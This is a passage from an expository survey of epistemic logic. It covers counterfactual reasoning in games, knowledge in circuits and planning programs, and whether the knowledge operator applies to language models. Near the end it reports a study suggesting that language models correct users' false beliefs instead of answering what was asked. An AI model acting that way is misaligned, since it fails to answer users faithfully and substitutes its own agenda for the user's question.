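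Under F3, A's going on at her first move doesn't change her plan for the last move, and under F4 it gives B no reason to doubt what that plan is. In *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games*, Stalnaker (1996, reprinted in 2016) insists on this distinction between causes and evidence, pointing out that one player's choice may be evidence about another's without influencing it. Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2014), in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, quote Stalnaker's later complaint that Aumann's argument "conflates epistemic and causal independence". The complaint is fair if we want to know what real players would believe. F4 is reasonable if A's unexpected move was accidental, but not if it may show how she thinks.

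To see how much depends on f, consider six worlds for the three-move game:

| World | A's first move | B's plan | A's plan for the last move | Worlds B can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | Stop | Go on | Stop | g1 |
| g2 | Stop | Stop | Stop | g2 |
| g3 | Go on | Go on | Stop | g3, g4 |
| g4 | Go on | Go on | Go on | g3, g4 |
| g5 | Go on | Go on | Stop | g5 |
| g6 | Go on | Stop | Stop | g6 |

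A can't tell g1 from g2, but in the other four worlds she knows which world she is in. Let g1 be the actual world. A stops at once. This is rational because, for all she knows, B would stop if she went on. B knows that A plans to stop at the last move.

Is it rational for B to plan to go on? Let b be "B gets to move". In both g3 and g5, b is true and the plans from B's move onwards are the same as in g1, so F3 allows f to pick either one.

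- If f(g1, b) is g3, B would not be able to rule out g4, where he gets 4. His plan is rational, because he would not know that stopping was better. If he gave g4 a probability above 1/3, going on would also have the higher expected payoff.
- If f(g1, b) is g5, B would know that A was going to stop at the last move. His plan is irrational.

F4 allows only g5. But the truth clause for K doesn't use f, so every sentence built from basic sentences with "not", "and", "or" and K has the same truth value at each world in both models. The players therefore know the same things about the game, each other's plans and each other's knowledge in both models, yet B is rational in only one of them.

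They come apart only when a K occurs inside a counterfactual. Let s be "A's plan for the last move is to stop", and let K stand for B's knowledge:

- K(b > s) is true at g1 in both models. B knows that if he got to move, A's plan would be to stop.
- b > Ks is false at g1 if f picks g3, and true if f picks g5. It means that if B got to move, he would *know* that A's plan was to stop.

A stops at once in both models, so the dispute here affects B's plan but not the outcome. Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, proves that in centipede games, a well-known family with this structure, the first player stops at once if it is common knowledge at the start that the players will choose rationally at the points play actually reaches. In Stalnaker's own example, the dispute also affects the outcome.

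Stalnaker prefers to model players by their beliefs, because one player can falsely believe that another will stop but can't falsely know it. The model must then rank the worlds that conflict with a player's beliefs. For example, someone who believes they are in world x and ranks y above z will believe they are in y if they learn that they aren't in x. According to Stalnaker, a model that has only partitions can't represent such revisions, because its players are certain only of necessary truths and their own states of mind.

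One policy for revising beliefs leads back to the backward induction solution. Players have a "strong belief" in rationality if they keep believing that the others are rational until they learn something that contradicts it. Pacuit and Roy wrote in 2012 that, on the dominant view, rationality and common strong belief in rationality imply backward induction. In the three-move game, A may go on because she hopes to collect 3, so going on doesn't prove that she is irrational. B therefore still expects her to stop at the last move, so he stops. A foresees this and stops at once. This seems a better explanation than F4 because it allows B to learn from what A does. But it requires him to give no weight to the possibility that she has blundered whenever he can find a rational motive for her move.

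### Samet's hypothetical knowledge

In *Hypothetical Knowledge and Games with Perfect Information*, Samet (1993) objects to including plans in the description of a world. In his example, Alice can stop at (2, 2) or let Bob choose between (1, 1) and (3, 3). Suppose a model has a single world, where Alice stops and Bob plans to choose (1, 1). We would like to say that Alice stops because she knows Bob would act irrationally. But Bob doesn't act in this world, so "Bob chooses (1, 1)" and "Bob chooses (3, 3)" are both false, and nothing else in the model explains why he plans to choose (1, 1) rather than (3, 3).

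Samet's worlds therefore contain only what the players actually do. The players' plans come from a new operator, K^H E, which means that if H had been the case, the player would have known E. A player's cell in the partition represents their state of mind. A "hypothesis transformation" T takes the present cell P and a hypothesis H to the cell that the player thinks they would have been in if H had been true:

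K^H E is true at w if and only if E is true at every world in T(P, H), where P is the player's cell at w.

H must be true somewhere in T(P, H), since otherwise the player would know that H was false. If H is already true somewhere in P, T(P, H) is P, because the player has nothing to revise.

In the six-world example, B's cell at g1 contains only g1. If he got to move, his cell would be either {g3, g4} or {g5}, depending on T. He goes on in all three of those worlds, so his plan at g1 is to go on. T directly describes what B thinks he would believe after a surprise. Samet argued that logics of knowledge and of conditionals could not together express this idea, but *Hypothetical knowledge and counterfactual reasoning* (Halpern 1999) shows that they can, given some further assumptions.

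On Samet's account, common knowledge of rationality doesn't guarantee the backward solution. Even if A knows that B thinks he would act rationally, she may think that he would act differently if she went on. Samet replaces common knowledge with a chain of hypotheses. In the three-move game, it has three parts:

- A acts rationally at her first move.
- A thinks that if she went on, B would act rationally.
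- A thinks that if she went on, B would think that if he went on too, she would act rationally at the last move.

Samet proves that such a chain is always consistent and leads to the backward solution in every game of this type. But he also proves that the players must then think that if play had left the backward path, somebody would have been irrational. In this game that person is A, who must think that if she went on, she would have acted irrationally and B would still trust her to act rationally next time.

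Balkenborg and Winter's *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction* reaches a similar result in Aumann's framework. Players need to know that everyone is rational at later points, but not at earlier ones. Backward induction is therefore coherent, but it requires players to ignore each other's past mistakes when predicting each other's future moves.

### Players who foresee each other in every world

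Everyone in this dispute agrees that A's earlier move would have been the same if B had chosen differently. Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy develop a theory for players who think otherwise. Their players assume that A has foreseen B's choice and would have foreseen a different choice if B had made one. This doesn't mean that B's choice causes A's earlier move.

This has been compared with Newcomb's problem, in which you can take a closed box alone or together with a second box containing a thousand dollars. A predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if he foresaw that you would take it alone. People disagree about which world is the closest one in which they choose differently. Those who take only the closed box assume that if they had taken both, the predictor would have foreseen it, while those who take both assume that the contents would have been the same whatever they did.

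In the three-move game, this kind of reasoning starts from the first move:

1. Suppose that everyone foresees that A will go on and B will stop. A would get 0, so she would stop at once and take 1. The prediction would make itself false, so this can't be the outcome.
2. The other outcomes that are possible if A goes on give her 2 or 3. Both are better than 1, so she goes on.
3. B can't stop, because step 1 has ruled that out. So he goes on.
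4. At the last move, A stops and takes 3.

A gets 3 and B gets 1, which is better for both than (1, 0). Fourny and colleagues prove that their method always gives exactly one outcome, and that no other outcome is better for both players. The method also avoids the question of what B would believe after a surprise, because it makes no assumptions about points that play doesn't reach.

Step 3 is the weak point. Once A has gone on, B could stop and get 2 instead of 1. According to the theory, if B were going to stop, A would have foreseen it and B would never have had the chance to move. Anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem will object that A has already gone on, whatever B now does.

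*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) extends the idea to games in which the players choose at the same time and no player is indifferent between two outcomes. The "perfectly transparent equilibrium" assumes that players are rational, and know each other's strategies, in all possible worlds. To find it, we work out the best payoff each player can guarantee, delete every outcome that gives any player less than they can guarantee, and repeat with the outcomes that are left. Sometimes none remain, and the game has no such equilibrium.

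In Fourny's version of the prisoner's dilemma, the players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting guarantees at least 1 and cooperating guarantees only 0, so the first round deletes both outcomes in which someone gets 0. In the two remaining outcomes, each player gets 1 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. The second round therefore deletes mutual defection, and the players cooperate.

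*Kripke Semantics of the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium* (Fourny, 2018) defines the possible worlds for this reasoning. Each world has an outcome and a level, and a world at level k is logically possible only if its outcome survives k rounds of deletion. In the basic model, each world is epistemically accessible only from itself, so the players know every fact. A second relation determines which worlds they consider logically possible. If a player changes strategy, the selection function picks a world one level down.

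This works as intended at level 2. If one of two cooperating players defected, f would pick a world where both defect, which is worse for them. But from level 3, f must pick a world at level 2, and no logically possible world there contains a defection. It therefore picks an impossible world, where Fourny assigns truth values directly, as Rantala does, and sets "everyone is rational" to true. At level 1, Fourny needs another kind of world, where players treat everything as possible and nothing as necessary.

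The players thus lose some logical omniscience with each counterfactual step in exchange for knowing all the facts. Fourny conjectures that no useful model can combine knowledge of all the facts, full logical omniscience and rationality in every possible world. He calls the assumption about factual knowledge "outrageously unrealistic", but adds that players will reach the same outcome if they merely believe that they can all predict each other.

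If players must be rational whatever they do and only one choice is rational, no possible world contains any of the other choices, so impossible worlds are hard to avoid. Halpern and Pass use a weaker condition in *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2013). Each player is rational and believes that the *other* players would still be rational if she switched strategies, that they would have the same kind of belief about everyone else, and so on. She doesn't have to believe that she would still be rational, so she can treat her own switch as an ordinary mistake.

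## Choosing the relation for robots, planners and language models

A game theorist can stipulate what each player can rule out and then work out what follows. Someone building a machine also has to make sure that its parts provide the knowledge the model attributes to it. An accessibility relation explains little unless it is based on such parts. Werner (2025), in *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence*, makes this complaint about a theory of intention, arguing that its accessibility relations give little insight into how intentions relate to plans or to information about the world. Designers of robots base R on the machine's physical state, and designers of planning programs base it on a list of starting situations and a rule for updating them, but nobody has settled what to base it on for language models.

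### A circuit that knows the ground is wet

In the 1980s, the usual view in artificial intelligence was that a machine knows a fact if it stores a sentence stating it or can derive one from other stored sentences. *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics* (Rosenschein, 1985) contrasts this view with the "situated-automata" approach, which analyzes knowledge as a relation between the state of a machine and the state of its environment.

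Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1990), in *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems*, describe a machine as a set of locations, such as registers, each of which has a value at each time. A world is a complete history of these values, and the designer keeps only the histories that are consistent with the laws of nature and any other constraints. Then:

> Location x knows p at a world and time if and only if p is true at every world and time where x has the same value.

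This is the rule of sameness of information, with the value of x as the local state. It applies to any part of a machine, so one register can know something that another doesn't.

A survey page from 1994, *Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, quotes an example of Kaelbling's in which a designer specifies three things. Whenever an input bit is on, it is raining. Whenever it is raining, the ground is wet. And if the ground is wet, it stays wet until the sun comes out. The designer wants an output bit that is on only when the ground is wet. Suppose we add a second input, a sun bit, which is off only when the sun is not out. The following circuit then works:

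> At each tick, the output is on if the rain bit is on, or if the output was on at the previous tick and the sun bit is off.

This can be checked by induction. At the first tick, only the rain bit can turn the output on, so if the output is on, it is raining and the ground is wet. At later ticks, the output can also be on because it was on at the previous tick and the sun is not out. In that case, the ground was wet at the previous tick and still is. So whenever the output is on, it knows that the ground is wet.

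| Tick | Rain bit | Sun bit | Output | Does the output know that the ground is wet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off | Off | Off | No |
| 1 | On | Off | On | Yes |
| 2 | Off | Off | On | Yes |
| 3 | Off | On | Off | No |

The ground may still be wet at tick 3, but the output is also off in histories where the ground is dry. At tick 1 the rain bit knows that it is raining, but the output doesn't, because the output has the same value at tick 2, when the rain may have stopped. Rosenschein and Kaelbling show that two locations together carry all the information that each carries separately, so designers can develop parts independently and combine them.

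Sentences about rain and wet ground occur only in the designer's specification, not in the circuit, and any value would do in place of "on" as long as it occurred only when the ground was wet. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties*, point out that such a machine can satisfy the principles of S5 without storing formulas. Logical omniscience is harmless here because the machine counts as knowing the infinitely many sentences that follow from "the ground is wet" without having to write any of them down. A program called RULER does the reasoning in advance and produces a circuit that updates itself in a fixed time at each tick, however hard the circuit was to derive.

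### What the robot's designer assumes

A location's knowledge depends on the design of the whole system. Suppose that a robot's controller never lets it leave the garage in the rain. Then a sensor that detects grass under the wheels knows that it isn't raining. If an engineer changes the controller to let the robot out in the rain, the sensor loses this knowledge, although the sensor is unchanged. Rosenschein and Kaelbling observe that a given signal contains more information when the rest of the system is more constrained.

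The specification also has to be true. If somebody can turn a garden hose on the rain sensor, there are histories where the rain bit is on and the sky is clear, so the bit being on never counts as knowledge that it is raining. A weaker definition could require only that rain be very likely when the bit is on, but then information from different parts of the machine is harder to combine. Rain may be 95% likely when the bit is on, but very unlikely when a camera also detects the hose. Rosenschein and Michal Irani responded with a method in which designers state bounds on such probabilities.

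According to Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, this kind of knowledge is a tool for designers who are reasoning about a system. The system itself can't use it to answer questions. They also show that some models that obey S5 don't correspond to any state that certain machines could be in. Two robots, Alice and Bob, observe the weather and then exchange honest messages, and neither ever forgets anything. Let p be "It is raining in San Francisco". Alice doesn't know whether p is true, but she does know something about Bob: if it is raining, he knows that it is, and if it isn't, he hasn't found that out. This is consistent with S5, but the robots can't get into this state:

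1. Suppose p is false. Then neither robot knows that it is false.
2. If Bob told Alice "I don't know p", she could work out that p is false.
3. But two robots can't find out about the weather just by talking if neither had the information to begin with. So p is true.
4. The same argument applies wherever Alice has the same information. So she knows p, which contradicts the description of her state.

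The state becomes possible if p is about the communication system itself. Let p be "The line from Alice to Bob is working". Suppose Alice sends a greeting and it arrives. Bob now knows p, but Alice doesn't. She does know that either the line works and Bob knows this, or it is down and Bob can't tell, since for all he knows she sent nothing. Fagin and colleagues prove that S5 is complete for some kinds of system. They also prove that additional laws of knowledge hold for others, such as robots that never forget and whose environment doesn't affect their communication.

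### Knowing which action to take

The rain circuit only has to track its environment, but a planning program has to work out what would happen if it acted. Moore (1985), in *A Formal Theory Of Knowledge and Action*, points out that such a program must check both whether a plan's physical requirements are met and whether it has the information to carry the plan out. An agent may have a working dial in front of it and know that dialing the combination would open the safe, but still be unable to open it because it doesn't know the combination.

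Moore analyzes nearly all knowledge requirements for actions as knowing which action to take. The description "dial the combination of the safe" picks out different actions in different accessible worlds, while "dial 14-27-3" picks out the same one in all of them. The agent needs the second kind of description, which applies Kripke's notion of a rigid designator to actions. The analysis doesn't cover abilities such as playing the piano, which an expert on technique who has never practiced can't do. Moore treats the missing skill as a physical requirement, not a knowledge requirement.

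The planner also has to predict what it would know later. Scherl and Levesque (1993), in *The Frame Problem And Knowledge-Producing Actions*, extend Moore's work to actions such as a robot's sensing whether there is an object of a particular shape within its grasp. They use the situation calculus, a logical language in which a situation is a possible history of actions from some starting point. Write do(a, w) for the situation that results from doing a in w. The rule, which Petrick and Levesque (2002), in *Knowledge Equivalence in Combined Action Theories*, state in full, is then:

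> u is accessible from do(a, w) if and only if there is some v accessible from w such that u = do(a, v) and, if a senses whether p, p has the same truth value at w and v.

Suppose a robot takes Nora's place outside the door. The actual situation is w2, where the fan is running and the lamp is off. The robot hears the fan but can't rule out w1, where the lamp is on. It can flip a switch in the corridor, which toggles the lamp. It can also look under the door to see whether the lamp is on.

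The robot senses nothing when it flips the switch, so two situations are accessible from do(flip, w2): do(flip, w2) itself, where the lamp is now on, and do(flip, w1), where it is now off. The robot knows it has flipped the switch but still doesn't know whether the lamp is on.

The robot now performs look, which senses whether the lamp is on. The lamp is on in do(flip, w2) and off in do(flip, w1), so the rule removes the situation that started from w1. Only do(look, do(flip, w2)) remains accessible, so the robot knows that the lamp is on. It also knows that the lamp was initially off, because the remaining history started from w2.

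Because the rule contains "if and only if", it also determines what the robot doesn't learn. An action can also give the robot knowledge about the lamp without any sensing. If the switch always turned the lamp on, the lamp would be on in both situations after the flip, so the robot would know it was on. Moore doesn't count such actions as producing knowledge, since the agent could have predicted the result.

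### Starting situations and candidate actions

Before it acts, the robot can compare flipping the switch with waiting:

| Starting situation | If the robot flips the switch | If the robot waits |
|---|---|---|
| w1 (lamp on) | Lamp off | Lamp on |
| w2 (lamp off, actual) | Lamp on | Lamp off |

The rows are epistemic alternatives, because the robot can't tell which of them it is in. The columns are candidate actions, and the two results in a row are different ways for events to go on from the same start. Before the robot decides, it may not be able to rule out either column. As Moore explains, acting filters out the courses of events in which the agent does something else. Once the robot flips the switch, do(wait, w2) is a merely counterfactual possibility. The rule never makes it accessible from do(flip, w2), because every situation accessible after an action results from that same action.

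If the robot wants the lamp on, it needs an action that succeeds in every accessible row, and neither column gives one. "Flip the switch if the lamp is off, and otherwise wait" would succeed in both rows, but the robot can't follow it without knowing which row it is in. Lespérance, Levesque and colleagues (2000) give a similar example, in which an agent knows that one of two doors hides a treasure and the other a monster, but not which. The agent would be certain to reach the treasure by following the plan "if the treasure is behind door 1, go through door 1, and otherwise go through door 2", but it doesn't know how to carry out that plan.

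Moore therefore requires that an agent following a conditional plan know whether the condition is true by the time it has to act on it. Before starting, the agent only has to know what to do first and that it will know what to do at each later step. "Look, and then flip the switch if the lamp is off" meets this requirement, because looking leaves only one row.

### What the planner's designer assumes

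The planner's R comes from its designer, not from a physical correlation. The designer writes down which situations are accessible at the start, and the rule determines which are accessible after each action. Scherl and Levesque show that if R is reflexive and transitive at the start, it remains so after every action. For reflexivity, the proof is that if w is accessible from itself, do(a, w) meets every condition for being accessible from itself, since p has the same truth value at w as at w. Sensing therefore never eliminates the actual situation, so the rule describes sensors that never make mistakes.

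The rule also assumes that the robot knows what its actions do, because the same function *do* is used for the actual situation and for every situation the robot can't rule out. To represent a robot that isn't sure what the switch controls, the designer has to add starting situations in which the wiring is different.

Computing with R can also take a lot of computation, because a language with n basic facts can require checking 2ⁿ distinguishable worlds, which is more than a billion for 30 facts. Petrick and Levesque study a method from Demolombe and Pozos Parra that needs less computation. It uses no worlds and records for each basic fact whether the agent knows it to be true and whether the agent knows it to be false. Petrick and Levesque prove that, under certain restrictions, the two methods give the same answer about which basic facts an agent knows after any sequence of actions, and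 they extend this result to a large class of more complex sentences. But the method without worlds can't directly record that the treasure is behind door 1 or door 2 when the agent doesn't know which.

### What a language model's local state might be

A language model is a neural network that developers train to continue text. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. When the model processes a text, it computes other numbers, called activations, in a series of layers. No designer specified what these numbers mean, so anyone who wants to apply K to the model has to choose a local state after training.

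Suppose the local state is the text in view. If the text includes the sentence "The lamp is on", the model knows that it has received this sentence, but it doesn't know that the lamp is on, because somebody could have typed the same words when the lamp was off. Any two models with the same text in view know the same things, however they were trained.

If we include the weights in the model's state, the model can know much more. If France had moved its capital to Lyon long ago, people would have written different things, and training on that text would have produced different weights. But the weights would be the same in a world where Paris was not the capital and everyone had written that it was. The model therefore knows that Paris is the capital only if we exclude such worlds, just as the receiver of a message knows its content only if we exclude worlds with memory faults.

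If we exclude those worlds, we get the opposite problem. The model then counts as knowing every fact that its exact weights determine, including facts that no question could get it to state, much like the body in Williamson's blood pressure example.

The third option is to use the activations, for example those in one layer. If the weights are fixed, the activations depend only on the text. Rosenschein and Kaelbling describe functions as a form of forgetting, because a function can give two inputs the same output but can't give one input two outputs. So a layer's activations may carry less information than the text carries in a model with those weights, but not more. Researchers can therefore ask where in the network a piece of information gets lost. They often train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read some property of the text from the activations. If the probe succeeds on new texts,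 the activations carry information about that property, but the rest of the network may not use it. If the probe fails, the information may still be there in a form too complicated for the probe to read.

| Local state | Situations the model can't tell apart | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Text in view | Any two with the same text | Training adds nothing to what the model knows |
| Text and weights | Any two with the same text and the same weights | The model knows facts it could never state |
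| Activations in one layer | Any two with the same activations in that layer | Different layers may know different things |

None of these relations distinguishes models that can multiply from models that can't. Because of logical omniscience, every model counts as knowing the product of 4,871 and 6,293, even one that always gets it wrong. To tell them apart, we have to look at the answers they compute, as in the definition of algorithmic knowledge.

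### Tests of reasoning about knowledge

Knowing something and reasoning about knowledge are separate abilities. The rain circuit knows that the ground is wet but can't answer any question about what someone knows. A program could solve every puzzle about what Nora can rule out without any information about a real lamp. Most experiments that connect language models with epistemic logic test reasoning about knowledge.

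In *MindGames* (2023), Damien Sileo and Antoine Lernould used dynamic epistemic logic, which models how announcements and observations change what people know, to generate puzzles with provably correct answers, then expressed the puzzles in English. They tested families of models with 70 million to 6 billion weights and with 350 million to 174 billion, and found that larger models did not consistently do better than chance. GPT-4 did better than the others but still made mistakes.

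In *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Wesley Holliday, Matthew Mandelkern and Cedegao Zhang tested whether 29 models could tell valid from invalid inferences involving "if", "might" and "must". For example, the lamp might be on and it might be off for Nora in the corridor, but it doesn't follow that it might be both. Every model made some basic mistakes, though fewer when asked to reason step by step. Even the best models gave inconsistent answers across different questions.

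In *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (November 2025), Mirac Suzgun and colleagues gave 24 models a larger test, with 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. In one kind of question, a user states a belief and then asks whether they hold it. The right answer is yes even if the belief is false, since belief, unlike knowledge, doesn't require truth. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% when the belief was true to 64.4% when it was false, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Newer models in the study answered correctly about 95% of the time when a third person held the false belief, but only 62.6% of the time when the user did.

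The difference between the last two figures suggests that the models were probably correcting users instead of answering the question. If the main problem had been a failure to understand that beliefs can be false, it would also have affected the questions about third persons. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested, so these results show how to test reasoning about knowledge but aren't evidence that current models would make the same mistakes.

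### Whether to apply K to language models

The first objection to using K for language models is that nobody can list the assumptions that define the set of worlds for a model trained on a large part of what people have written. The designer of the rain circuit can list the assumptions about rain and sun and prove that the output is on only when the ground is wet. A language model's states are at best reliably correlated with facts, and, as in the hose example, a strong correlation can disappear when we take more of the machine's state into account. K also implies that a model knows all the logical consequences of its information, although its next answer may contradict them. To decide whether to trust a model's answers, it is better to measure how often they are right.

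The case for applying K to a language model is that K doesn't require consciousness, understanding or stored sentences. Fagin, Halpern and their coauthors already apply it to wires, and a language model's states depend on its inputs just as a wire's do. It would be arbitrary to apply K to the rain circuit but rule out a language model on principle.

K is most useful for showing what a model *doesn't* know, because this takes only one pair of situations, not a complete list of worlds. Suppose a nurse and someone pretending to be a nurse send a model exactly the same words, and the model has no other information about them. If its local state is the text and weights, the model doesn't know that the nurse is a nurse, however capable it is. Its answers may vary if they are partly random, but the variation can't depend on who is asking. A developer who wants the model to give certain information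 only to nurses has to provide some further input that an impostor would not have, such as a verified account.
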